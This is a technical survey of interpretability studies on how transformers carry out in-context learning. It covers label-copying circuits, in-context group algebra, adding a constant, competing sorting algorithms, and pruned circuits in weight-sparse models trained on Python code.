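### The inference circuit published at ICLR 2025

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, had proposed a similar circuit in a paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their models were Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and Falcon, with 7 and 40 billion. Their account has three steps:

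- The model encodes each text at the token just before its label, such as a colon.
- Attention heads merge this encoding into the label's position.
- Heads at the end of the prompt find the label positions whose texts resemble the query, and copy their labels.

They tested the steps by cutting the attention links between positions. Llama 3 8B scored 68.6% with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none. Cutting all links from the labels to the end of the prompt should have removed the demonstrations' benefit, but accuracy fell only to 58.3%. The proposed route therefore accounts for a little over half of the benefit. Cutting the links from the colons to the labels lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points.

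Cho and colleagues attribute the remainder to parallel routes. For example, a colon late in the prompt can copy results from earlier colons, which have already acted as the end of a shorter prompt. Cho and colleagues mostly used ordinary labels, so the model could also answer partly from memory. Gao and Gao's arbitrary labels prevent this, and their separate patches to keys and values show how the heads use each part of a slot. In both studies, the main operation is matching the query to earlier sentences and copying their labels. The studies differ on how the class reaches the label, because Gao and Gao's heads read it from the words of the sentence rather than from a separator.

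### Contextualize-then-aggregate in Gemma-2 2B

Both accounts treat the demonstrations largely as separate records. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether separate records are enough. They used the pretrained model Gemma-2 2B and five tasks, including naming a country's capital and capitalising a word. They kept the links from each demonstration's input to its output, and from the outputs and the query to the end of the prompt. They replaced what passed along the other links with values from a prompt of random words.

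| Task, with ten demonstrations | Full model | Separate examples only | With links between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Capital city | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Capitalising | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

The last column shows the circuit chosen for each task. The circuit for copying needed no links between examples. On the other tasks, the model first adjusts its representation of each example using earlier ones (contextualizing), then gathers the results at the end of the prompt (aggregating). The links between examples mostly carry information about the kind of input or output, for example that the answers are cities.

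Links between examples matter more when the examples are ambiguous. Verbs like "put" have the same form in the present and the past, so they fit both the past-tense task and a copying task. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model scored 95% and the circuit with separate examples only 56%. A larger set of links between positions raised this to 90%. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information from the three clear examples with information from a prompt in which every example was clear, accuracy fell from 90% to 46%. So the clear examples helped partly because the model had used the ambiguous ones when processing them.

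Gao and Gao's repeat signal also depends on links between examples, because its detectors attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. In both accounts, the model doesn't process its examples entirely separately, although the links carry different information.

They disagree about how the model selects which examples to attend to. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the query or key vectors on the links from outputs to the end of the prompt with vectors from other prompts for the same task. If the heads attended more to examples similar to the query, this should have directed them to the wrong ones, but accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks. For capitals, it went from 80% to 81%.

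The difference between the tasks could explain this. In the capitals task, every example illustrates the same rule and the answer comes from the model's weights, so favouring one example over another would help little. In the sentence task, half of the label positions contain the wrong answer, so the model has to select among them. Bakalova and colleagues consider similarity-based copying reasonable for text classification and expect other circuits for other tasks. Patching query and key vectors in Gemma-2 on prompts labelled "foo" and "bar" would show whether the conflict comes from the task or the model.

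## Algebra with symbols defined only in the prompt

In Gao and Gao's prompts with ordinary sentences, only the labels were arbitrary. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Algebra*, gave every symbol a new meaning in each sequence. They trained small transformers from scratch on products from finite groups, then worked out which of several possible methods the models had learnt.

A finite group is a finite set with a rule that combines any two elements, in a given order, into an element of the same set. The rule is associative, meaning (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

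For example, the rotations of a square by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. Rotating by 180° and then by 270° makes 450°, which is the same as 90°. To turn this group into a sequence, a program gives each rotation a random letter, say m for 0°, g for 90°, k for 180° and p for 270°, and lists some products:

```
gk=p, km=k, kk=m, kp=g, kg=
```

The model receives only the letters, and in the next sequence g might be the identity or belong to a different group. The right answer here is p, and there are at least three ways to find it:

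- The first fact is gk=p. If the order doesn't matter, kg is also p.
- With k on the left, the answers so far are k, m and g. In a group, combining k with different elements always gives different results, so p is the only letter left.
- Because g is kp, kg = k(kp) = (kk)p = mp. The fact km=k shows that m is the identity, so mp is p.

A correct answer therefore doesn't show which method the model used. However, the first method fails in groups where order matters. For example, flipping a square from left to right and then turning it by 90° gives a different result from turning it first and then flipping it.

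### Training on groups

The main model has four layers, each with eight attention heads, and a running vector of 1,024 numbers. Its vocabulary is 16 letters, an equals sign and a comma. Each training sequence contained 200 facts from cyclic groups, which work like the rotations above, and dihedral groups, which contain both the rotations and the reflections of a regular polygon. A sequence could mix several groups as long as they needed no more than 16 letters in total.

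Todd and colleagues' held-out test used queries whose product had not appeared earlier in the sequence in either order, so the model could not copy the answer. The model got 99.4% right. A smaller version, with a running vector of 256 numbers, got only 61.3% right but was perfect when it could copy, so a test that allowed copying would have hidden most of the difference between the two.

### Five methods and what they can solve

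Todd and colleagues considered five methods and wrote a program for each one that checks whether a sequence contains the facts the method needs:

- Copying needs an earlier fact with the same two letters in the same order.
- Swapped-order copying needs the same two letters in the opposite order.
- Identity recognition needs a fact which shows that one of the query's letters is the identity. The answer is then the other letter.
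- Cancellation collects every letter that has appeared in a fact with either of the query's letters. It then removes the answers to facts with the same left-hand letter or the same right-hand letter as the query, and succeeds if only the right answer remains.
- Associativity needs a set of facts that combine to give the answer, as in the third solution above.

They ran these programs on training sequences of different lengths to find out how many each method could solve. They also built five test sets, each designed so that only one method would work. The table gives both results as percentages.

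| Method | Share of training sequences | Accuracy on its own test set, 5 facts | 50 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 67.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapped-order copying | 12.1 | 92 | 98 | 99 |
| Identity recognition | 4.2 | 94 | 99 | 98 |
| Cancellation | 2.7 | 57 | 97 | 76 |
| Associativity | 3.6 | 65 | 60 | 40 |

No sequence counts towards more than one method's share. Cancellation could therefore solve many more than 2.7% of the sequences, but simpler methods already solve most of those it could solve. Copying has such a large share because products soon repeat. A group of eight elements has only 64 ordered products, so after 199 random facts from that group there is a 96% chance that the next product has already appeared.

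When copying is blocked, identity recognition solves about 29% of sequences instead of 4%, and cancellation and associativity together account for most of the rest. In total, the methods cover 84.7% of these held-out sequences, averaged over different lengths.

The five methods cover 90.4% of the training sequences, and the model answers 92.4% correctly. The similar totals are only weak evidence that the model uses these methods, because it could be right about a different set of sequences. In fact, the two sets must differ. If the model gets about 60% of the associativity cases right, the sequences that the methods cover can contribute at most 89 percentage points to its accuracy. The other 3.4 points must come from the 9.6% of sequences that none of the methods can solve, where the model would be right about a third of the time. It could achieve this by eliminating some letters and guessing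 among the rest.

Partial elimination could also explain much of the score on the associativity test. If a model narrows the answer to two letters and guesses, it will be right half the time without combining any facts. The score is also unstable. A separate evaluation on 128 sequences gave 86% for a model of the same size and 52% for one with eight layers. The evidence that these models use associativity is therefore weak, and Todd and colleagues looked for internal mechanisms only for the other four methods.

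Accuracy on the cancellation and associativity tests also fell in the longest sequences, although more facts usually helped on ordinary held-out queries. To keep the other methods from working, a long test sequence has to leave out many facts that would normally appear, so it may differ too much from the training sequences.

### A head that copies wrong answers

A single head in the last layer does most of the copying. Todd and colleagues took this head's output on sequences where the answer could be copied and patched it into sequences where it couldn't. This raised the probability of the copied answer by an average of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. For swapped-order copying, the effect was 0.48. Every other head had a much smaller effect in both tests.

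This head doesn't check whether copying is valid. When the experimenters inserted a second version of a fact with a wrong answer, the head attended to both versions and raised the scores of both answers. In sequences from dihedral groups, where order can matter, the letter whose score the head raised most was the letter it attended to most in 97% of cases, but it was the correct answer to only 32.5% of the swapped-order queries. The model's final accuracy was much higher, so other parts of the model must correct the head's errors.

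Identity recognition has two parts. One head raises the scores of both letters in the query, and the copying head lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts have shown to be the identity. If m is the identity and the query is mg, the scores of m and g both rise, then m's score falls, leaving g with the highest score.

To test the first part, the experimenters found a direction in the last attention layer's output that separates queries containing the identity from other queries. When they added this direction to 5,000 sequences whose queries didn't contain the identity, the model answered with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time, although neither can be correct in a group, and gave the two letters nearly equal scores. When the experimenters also inserted a false fact implying that the left-hand letter was the identity, the model chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time.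 A false fact about the right-hand letter made it choose the left-hand one 79.6% of the time. This is strong evidence for both parts, because each intervention produced the specific error that the account predicts.

Cancellation involves more heads. One puts 74% of its attention on the answers to facts whose left-hand letter matches the query's, and lowers those answers' scores. Another puts 57% of its attention on the answers to facts whose right-hand letter matches, and lowers their scores too. To test the mechanism causally, Todd and colleagues searched for a small set of directions that would control which letters count as possible answers. They patched only these directions from one sequence into another, so that the possible answers came from the first sequence and the eliminated answers from the second. With 16 directions in the last attention layer's output, the model gave the predicted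 letter 99.9% of the time.

A search that is free to choose its directions might find some that force the right output but that the model doesn't normally use, though this is less likely because similar searches failed at most other points in the network. A second search found 16 directions that control which letters are eliminated. Its accuracy was only about 75% at first, but nearly perfect once the experimenters removed queries that involved the identity. About 71% of held-out queries don't involve the identity, so the model seems to answer the rest by its separate identity method.

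### The order in which the methods appear

The model learnt these methods in roughly the same order in every training run. It first learnt which letters belong to the same group and began to raise the scores of both query letters. At this stage it got about half of the identity queries right, as it would by guessing between the two letters. It then learnt copying, followed by swapped-order copying. Identity recognition and cancellation improved together after that, perhaps because both work by lowering the scores of wrong answers. Accuracy on associativity sequences rose last.

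Mixing more groups into each sequence made the models generalise sooner and usually raised their accuracy on held-out queries. In a sequence from a single group, products repeat more often, so copying solves more of the training data and leaves fewer errors for other methods to correct.

### Unseen groups and structures without rules

A new group is a stronger test than new letters because the model can't have stored the group's table of products. Todd and colleagues tested the model on three eight-element groups that were absent from training, and it did about as well on them as on familiar groups of the same size. When the sequence contained enough facts, the model was also nearly perfect on a semigroup, which is associative but needn't have an identity or inverses.

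The model did much worse on a quasigroup. In a quasigroup's table of products, every letter appears exactly once in each row and column, as in a completed sudoku. Cancellation is therefore still valid, but the rule needn't be associative. When copying was impossible, accuracy was at most 50%, even after 200 facts. On sequences where cancellation left only one possible letter, however, accuracy reached 100% after about 50 facts. The model therefore seems to have learnt cancellation as a method that works wherever its condition holds, rather than as a fact about the groups in its training data.

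Accuracy was close to zero on a magma, which is a set with any rule for combining two elements. If the products follow no pattern, the earlier ones give no information about a new one, so no method could do well without copying. This failure is therefore weak evidence about the model's abilities. The quasigroup results are more informative because they separate queries that the model's methods can solve from those they can't.

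### Adding a constant in pretrained models

Numbers differ from the letters in these sequences because a pretrained model already knows what they mean. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, studied a task in which the prompt contains five demonstrations of adding the same hidden constant:

```
12→19, 45→52, 3→10, 80→87, 31→38, 64→
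```

In this example, the constant k is 7 and the answer is 71. Across the task, inputs range from 1 to 100 and k ranges from 1 to 30. If the model recognises the task as adding a constant, it only has to learn which of the 30 possible values k has, which is about 4.9 bits of information. Llama-3-8B-instruct, a pretrained model that was given the task only in the prompt, got 87% of the answers right.

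To find the heads that carry k, Hu and colleagues summed the heads' average outputs for each constant into a function vector that could replace the demonstrations. They gave each head an adjustable weight in the sum and trained the weights to make the vector as effective as possible. This method selected 33 heads, and function vectors built from them gave 85% accuracy. Choosing 33 heads by their individual effects, as earlier work had done, gave only 31%.

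They then reduced the set to three heads, which still gave 79%. Ablating those three in ordinary prompts lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%. The three heads are nearly sufficient to convey k, but the model has other ways of finding it, because 43% is far above what guessing among 30 constants would give. The experiment doesn't show that three heads are enough for the whole task, since the rest of the network still has to add k to the query.

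### How the heads represent the constant

Each head's output is a vector of 128 numbers, but six directions account for 97% of the variation among the 30 constants. Keeping only these directions lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%. After a change of coordinates, the six values rise and fall in regular waves as k increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50.

A wave with a period of 10 is like the hand of a clock with ten hours. It points the same way for 7, 17 and 27, so it gives the last digit but not the tens. On a clock with 50 hours, 7 is at 50° and 17 is at 122°, so longer periods can distinguish them. Hu and colleagues tested this by removing the directions with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The model then got the last digit wrong much more often, and these errors accounted for nearly all of its wrong answers. Removing only the direction with a period of 2 made little difference. The 28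 neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B add also track remainders, so both studies suggest a similar representation of numbers.

The heads extract most of their information from the answer in each demonstration. In the example above, they extract a signal for 19 − 12 = 7 at 19. They do this even if the demonstrations use different constants, so each demonstration contributes its own estimate of k. When the signal from one demonstration is unusually strong, the signals from the others are usually weaker. Hu and colleagues suggest, based on these negative correlations, that later demonstrations correct errors in earlier ones, but the correlations could also arise if the model only adjusted the overall strength of the signals.

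Results from other models are mixed. In Llama-3.2-3B, function vectors from three heads gave 70% accuracy, compared with 64% for ordinary demonstrations. In Qwen-2.5-7B, function vectors from three heads gave only 29%, compared with 91% for demonstrations, and only one of those heads showed regular waves. Qwen splits numbers into digits, whereas the Llama models have a single token for each number below 100. Hu and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference, but the models also differ in their training data and design.

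*Function Induction and Task Generalization* studies a related task in pretrained models, off-by-one addition, in which the demonstrations show sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. The model has to do ordinary addition and then add 1. The paper traces a mechanism by which models get from the ordinary sum to the altered one.

### Fixed and changing meanings

A model can place numbers on clocks because 7 means the same thing in every text. The letter g in the algebra task has no fixed value, so training can't give it a useful position on any clock. Todd and colleagues conclude that the structure of a task influences whether a model learns geometric methods, like the ones for numbers, or symbolic ones, like cancellation. The comparison with Llama can't prove this, because the two models also differ in size and training.

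*Assign and Add* (2026) studies a case in between, with a model trained on modular arithmetic, in which totals wrap round as on a clock. The prompt assigns values to variables, but the number tokens always keep the same meaning. In the second layer, attention collects the two numbers and the feed-forward part adds them. This part of the network alone produced the right sum for 99.94% of pairs of numbers. The model could still use fixed representations of numbers when the variables' meanings changed, because it could first look up each variable's value.

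Pretrained models can also follow rules about symbols with no fixed meaning. In an ABA rule, the third token repeats the first, as in "lum tev lum", and in an ABB rule it repeats the second. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained small transformers on these two rules with arbitrary tokens, following earlier work on pretrained models. Some attention heads represented a token's role in the pattern, A or B, instead of the token itself. A later step used the rule to choose which of the query's two tokens to repeat.

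*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traces a three-stage circuit for abstract rules in three families of pretrained models. Patching activations from prompts with more demonstrations into prompts with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, and patching them into prompts with one raised it from 17% to 88%. Much of the circuit works before the model has seen enough examples to answer reliably. But rules like ABA only require the model to choose a token and copy it, so they are a much easier test than the algebra queries that need cancellation.

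## Sorting: two learned algorithms with the same score

Todd and colleagues found several methods inside one small network. Separate small transformers trained to sort numbers can also learn different methods, even when they see the same training data and all score 100%. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained such networks from scratch on sorting alone. Their results therefore show what a transformer can learn, but not what a pretrained model does when it sorts a list in its prompt or checks whether one is sorted, as in Jin and colleagues' task.

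### Picking the next larger number

Each training sequence contains 16 different whole numbers in random order, a separator, and the same numbers in ascending order. A shorter version with five numbers could look like this:

```
40 13 95 12 14 | 12 13 14 40 95
```

The model produces the sorted numbers one at a time. At the separator it has to give the smallest number, and at each later position the next larger number in the list. At 14, for example, the answer is 40.

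A single attention head can do most of the computation needed to find the next number in sorted order. Suppose the current number is z, and the head gives each larger number t a score of −(t − z)/2 and ignores the rest. When z is 14, the candidates 40 and 95 score −13 and −40.5, so nearly all the attention goes to 40. When z is 12, the candidates 13 and 14 score −0.5 and −1, so 13 gets only 62% of the attention and 14 gets 38%. The head then outputs a blend of the two, and a later feed-forward layer has to pick out 13.

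Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this procedure in a small transformer trained to sort (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*). They rewrote the network as a program and deleted the lines that had little effect on its output. In the remaining program, one attention step favours the smallest number above the current one, and a second step narrows the resulting mix of numbers to a single choice. If no larger number exists, the attention spreads out, which signals the program to stop.

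### Removing the second attention layer

Sorting needs only one attention layer, but Gatmiry and colleagues gave their main models two, with one head each. They left out the usual information about each number's position, because a model that relies on positions may fail at positions it has not seen. The numbers ranged from 1 to 256 in their main comparison. They kept the order of the training data fixed and changed only the random initial weights.

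The models soon learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then ablated the second attention layer in each trained model. Some models still sorted every list, others sorted almost none, and very few fell in between. Ablating the first attention layer reduced accuracy to zero in every model. Gatmiry and colleagues call a model "single-stage" if it can sort without the second attention layer and "two-stage" if it can't.

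The two-stage models remained almost perfect on longer lists, up to the full set of 256 numbers, but the single-stage models made more and more errors as the lists grew. A perfect score on lists of 16 therefore doesn't show which algorithm a model learned. Testing another million random lists of that length would hardly help, because both kinds of model would get nearly all of them right.

Unusual lists of the same length can distinguish the two algorithms. Single-stage models fail on shuffled runs of consecutive integers, such as the numbers from 41 to 56, while two-stage models sort them correctly. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained models on lists of 32 numbers and tested them on 32 consecutive integers. The two-stage models made no errors, although such a list would appear only about once in 10³⁹ training lists. The single-stage models got 89% of the positions right. If their errors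 were independent, they would sort only about 3% of such lists without a mistake.

### Longer lists are more crowded

The gap between neighbouring numbers explains why a model that fails on consecutive integers also fails on long lists. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap in the sorted list is

(N + 1)/(K + 1)

and the share of gaps that are exactly 1 is, on average, K/N. With N = 256:

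| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

About 63% of training lists of 16 numbers contain at least one gap of 1, so single-stage models must be handling these gaps correctly to score 100%. Runs are much rarer, with three consecutive numbers in about one list in 20 and four in about one in 400. The difficulty probably comes from having several close candidates at once. In the example above, 13 got 62% of the attention when 14 was its only close competitor. The share for 13 would fall to 40% if the list also contained every number from 15 to 20.

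Gatmiry and colleagues measured this crowding by counting the numbers that received more than 4% of the attention. On lists of 16, the count was about 3.6 in the first attention layer of single-stage models, compared with 1.5 in two-stage models. On lists of 128, the counts were 8.7 and 3.1.

Changing the training data had the effect this explanation predicts. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64, where a quarter of the gaps are 1, sorted runs of consecutive integers perfectly. But every model failed abruptly on gaps above a certain size, and this limit shrank as the training lists got longer. Two-stage models could usually cross larger gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

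Earlier sorters had shown both symptoms. Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Execution Engines*, trained a transformer on lists of up to eight numbers and found that it sorted fewer than 10% of lists of 100. It confused close numbers such as 53 and 54, and its attention blurred on longer lists. They changed the network to mask each number once it had been sorted, which left fewer candidates. With this masking and a binary representation of the numbers, it sorted lists of 100 without error.

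Another approach keeps the same network and adds a second training task. *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (2023) reports that a two-layer transformer correctly sorted almost no lists of 100 numbers after standard training, but 92.6% of them when it was also trained to find the number that comes next after a given one.

### How two layers share the work

In two-stage models, the first attention layer tends to handle small gaps and the second handles large ones. When Gatmiry and colleagues ablated the second attention layer, most two-stage models still gave the right answer wherever the gap was 1, even though they could no longer sort whole lists. But a minority of models also failed at gaps of 1. The first layer alone was nearly always right about a gap of 1 after numbers above about 250, but nearly always wrong after small numbers.

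To test which layer controlled the answer, the researchers redirected each layer towards a wrong number and recorded how often the model output that number. They used 23 two-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 512. The first layer can affect the answer directly or through the second attention layer, so they changed only what it sent by the direct route.

At gaps of 1, redirecting either attention layer could change the answer, but the success rates varied widely between models. On about 20% of inputs, each redirection worked on its own. At gaps of 20, redirecting the first layer almost never worked, while redirecting the second nearly always did. This is good evidence that the second layer determines the answer when the gap is large.

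At typical gaps, the first attention layer of a two-stage model attends most to the correct next number about 86% of the time, and the second does so about 99.5% of the time. Even 99.5% isn't enough to sort every list, because if the errors were independent, about 8% of lists of 16 would contain at least one error. The feed-forward parts must therefore correct some of them.

Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the second layer is more accurate because the first narrows its search. Suppose the current number is 250 and the next is 262. The first layer might attend mostly to 270. The feed-forward part combines 250 and 270 into a new query, which matches numbers between the two. The second attention layer then only has to find the smallest number in that range.

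They tested this by forcing the first layer to attend to different numbers while keeping the current number at 250. The number the second layer attended to most usually lay between 250 and the forced target, and it rose with the target until it levelled off at about 300. When they split the first layer's attention among several numbers, the second layer's top choice mostly followed the smallest. Forcing the first layer's attention at the candidates' positions instead of the current number's made almost no difference. The first layer therefore influences the second layer's query at the current number but barely affects its keys for the candidates.

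These experiments show that the hint exists, but they provide less evidence that it explains why two-stage models can sort longer lists. The pattern broke down when the forced target was very close to the current number, as it usually is in a long list. The link to long lists is mostly a correlation. Among two-stage models trained on very short lists, those whose second layer attended to fewer numbers generalised further.

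### Initial weights and a second head

Small differences in the scale of the initial weights determined which algorithm a model learned. With numbers from 1 to 128 and an initial scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 made all of them two-stage, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 left none two-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights develops first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second has become useful, training does not push the second to contribute.

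The difficulty of the task also affects which algorithm a model learns. Nearly all models were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. Wider running vectors made two-stage models less common. With 32 entries, every model that learned the task was two-stage, and with 80 entries none was. One plausible reason is that a wider vector lets a single attention layer tell the numbers apart more easily.

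Other studies have found that length generalisation depends on chance in training. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports near-perfect addition of 100-digit numbers in some training runs and much worse results in others that differed only in their random seeds. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), accuracy on longer sums also varied considerably between runs trained on the same data, so the initial weights must have caused the variation.

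The number of attention layers a model uses doesn't by itself determine whether it can sort longer lists. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, single-stage models generalised as well:

| Network | Attention layers it needs | Sorts longer lists? |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 1 | No |
| One layer, two heads | 1 | Yes |
| Two layers, one head each | 1 | No |
| Two layers, one head each | 2 | Yes |
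| Two layers, two heads each | 1 | Yes |
| Four layers, one head each | 1 | No |
| Four layers, one head each | 2 or more | Yes |

The failure is thus specific to sorters that rely on a single head, and most transformers have many heads per layer. Huang and colleagues extracted a program with only one attention step, yet the model it came from still worked on lists of up to 150 items after they trained it on lists of fewer than 50. A good score on long lists doesn't identify the algorithm either. A one-layer network with two heads and a two-stage network with one head per layer can both achieve it, but ablation distinguishes them.

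### Finding a minimum and giving change

The advantage of two-stage models also depends on the task. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer network to output only the smallest number in a list of 16 numbers, drawn from 1 to 4,096 with repeats allowed. Training again produced both kinds of model, but this time the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

Each kind had a different weakness. Two-stage models made errors when many numbers were close to the minimum, and single-stage models made more errors when the list contained duplicates. Duplicates are difficult because their attention adds up. If the smallest number has a score of a₁ and each of n copies of the next smallest has a score of a₂, the smallest gets more attention than all the copies together only if

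a₁ − a₂ > ln n

With 20 copies, the difference must exceed 3.0. Numbers close to the minimum become much more common as lists grow. The second-smallest number is typically about 240 above the smallest in a list of 16, but only about 4 above it in a list of 1,024. Duplicates become more common too, but Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the crowding near the minimum matters more, which would explain why the two-stage models did worse.

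The third task was to give change by always taking the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 15, the model should output the remainders 3, 2, 1 and 0. (Three coins of 5 would use fewer coins, but the task is to follow the rule.) Like sorting, this requires repeatedly searching for a nearby number. Models that relied more on their second attention layer tended to generalise better to larger sets of coins, but the relationship was weaker, and the models formed a continuous range instead of two groups. Gatmiry and colleagues didn't trace the mechanisms for minimum-finding or coins in the same detail, so their explanations for these tasks are more tentative.

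### How sorting heads specialise

The size of the gaps between numbers in the training lists can also determine how heads in the same layer split the sorting task. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained networks with one attention layer, usually two heads and no feed-forward parts. Each list contained ten different numbers from 0 to 50, so the average gap between neighbouring numbers in sorted order was about 4.7.

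The network learned to sort within a few hundred steps. At first the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they split the numbers between them, with each head copying separate ranges. As this happened, a measure of the network's complexity fell. The measure is based on how far the weights can move without increasing the loss much.

When Urdshals and Urdshals removed widely spaced lists until the average gap was 2.2, the two heads first split the numbers between them. Later, one head copied all the numbers and the other lowered their scores. Ablating the second head didn't reduce accuracy, but it made the model slightly less confident. The final network was simpler than the one that split the numbers, but its loss was much higher on lists with ordinary spacing. In Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiments, the simpler solution was also worse outside its training conditions.

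How much the gaps varied also affected which algorithm the network learned. Among datasets with similar average gaps, those with the most uniform gaps left one head almost switched off, those with more varied gaps produced a suppressing head, and those with the most varied gaps led the heads to split the numbers. The order of training mattered too. Further training on closely spaced lists could turn a network that split the numbers into one with a suppressing head, but training on ordinary lists didn't reverse the change.

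Splitting the numbers also helps a head separate close candidates. In the scoring rule above, a steeper slope would make attention favor 13 over 14 more strongly, but the scores for the numbers 1 to 256 would then span a much wider range. A head that handles only part of the number range can have a steeper slope without such extreme scores. Urdshals and Urdshals found that heads had steeper slopes and covered smaller ranges of numbers when the average gap was smaller. This could explain why a second head let Gatmiry and colleagues' single-stage models sort longer lists, but neither study tested that explanation.

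### Sorting as optimal transport

In a different line of work, *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (Daneshmand, AISTATS 2026) proves that one fixed set of weights can approximately sort lists of any length. The proof treats sorting as a case of optimal transport, the problem of matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost.

For example, the numbers 5 and 2 can be sorted by matching them to slots at 1 and 2 so that the sum of the squared distances between numbers and slots is as small as possible. Putting 2 in the first slot and 5 in the second gives 1 + 9 = 10, while the reverse gives 16 + 0 = 16. The matching with the smallest sum always puts the numbers in ascending order, however long the list is.

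Daneshmand chose the weights by hand so that each layer of the transformer performs one step of gradient descent on this problem. The attention weights gradually approach the cheapest matching, or a slightly blurred version of it. For n numbers and ℓ layers, the error is at most proportional to

√n · e^(1/λ) / √ℓ

where λ controls the blur. Halving this bound takes four times as many layers. The input also needs extra columns, which the transformer uses as working memory. Daneshmand calls the process in-context learning, although the prompt contains no demonstrations.

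*Provable optimal transport with transformers* (Daneshmand, 2024), an earlier version, gives numerical examples. After 2,000 layers, the list 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0 became 0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73. The same weights also approximately sorted eight numbers. These results are much better than the guarantee. The experiments used λ = 0.005, which makes e^(1/λ) about 10⁸⁷, so the bound gives almost no information about a network with 2,000 layers.

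Daneshmand also trained a 20-layer transformer on lists of seven numbers, with the extra columns in its input. It gave good approximations for lists of eight and nine, and its attention became more accurate from layer to layer, as the proof would suggest. These results are evidence that training can find such an iterative method, but they cover only lists slightly longer than those in training. Gatmiry and colleagues' two-stage models sorted lists 16 times as long as their training lists with two attention layers.

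## Pruning to the smallest circuit: Python tasks in weight-sparse models

Gatmiry and colleagues distinguished their two sorting algorithms by ablating a whole attention layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to describe algorithms down to single connections. This is very hard in an ordinary transformer, where every neuron reads from every entry of the running vector, so they trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. They trained the models on general Python code, and the test tasks appeared only in the prompt.

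### Training with few connections

Most of the models have eight layers and running vectors of 2,048 numbers. After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping two of the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later training step makes it large enough to displace another.

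The program keeps all the weights at the start of training and steadily reduces the share it keeps over the first half. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. SparseGPT and Wanda instead remove weights from a model that has already been trained with all of them.

One component, a dense table, is exempt from the sparsity constraint. It adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token, so the model doesn't need to use its few nonzero weights for common pairs of tokens.

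### Twenty choices between two tokens

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For example:

- After `print("hello`, the model should close the string with `")`, and after `print('hello` with `')`.
- After `[1, 2, 3`, it should close the list with `]`, and after `[[1, 2, 3` with `]]`.
- If a variable started as a set, its name should be followed by `.add`, and if it started as a string, by `+=`.

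The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the detail that decides the answer, such as the opening quotation mark. A model that does not use this detail can do no better than chance.

### Learning which nodes to keep

Gao and colleagues pruned models to find the smallest part that could still do one particular task, whereas Jin and colleagues pruned them to see which abilities survived. Gao and colleagues removed nodes, which are single numbers inside the network: a neuron, one entry of a query, key or value vector, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the running vector. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads from one entry and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

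Each node has an adjustable number τ, and H(τ) is 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise. If x is the node's normal value and x̄ is its average over the training text, pruning replaces x with

H(τ) · x + (1 − H(τ)) · x̄

The model's weights stay fixed while the search adjusts every τ to minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

The team began tuning with c = 0.0001. At that value, removing 100 nodes is worthwhile if it raises the loss by less than 0.01. H jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its slope can't guide the search. The program uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

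After the search, the program adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. A model that split its probability equally between the two answers would have a loss of 0.69. The program also rescales and shifts the final scores, because pruning often leaves them badly calibrated. For each task and model, it tries 256 combinations of search settings.

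The averages come from general Python code, not the task's own prompts, so the circuit also has to supply whatever those prompts have in common. Gao and colleagues found that activation patching between paired prompts gave good scores more easily but missed parts of the circuit. For example, both prompts in a set-or-string pair use the same variable name, so patching can't find the components that copy the name.

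### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues found that, averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well.

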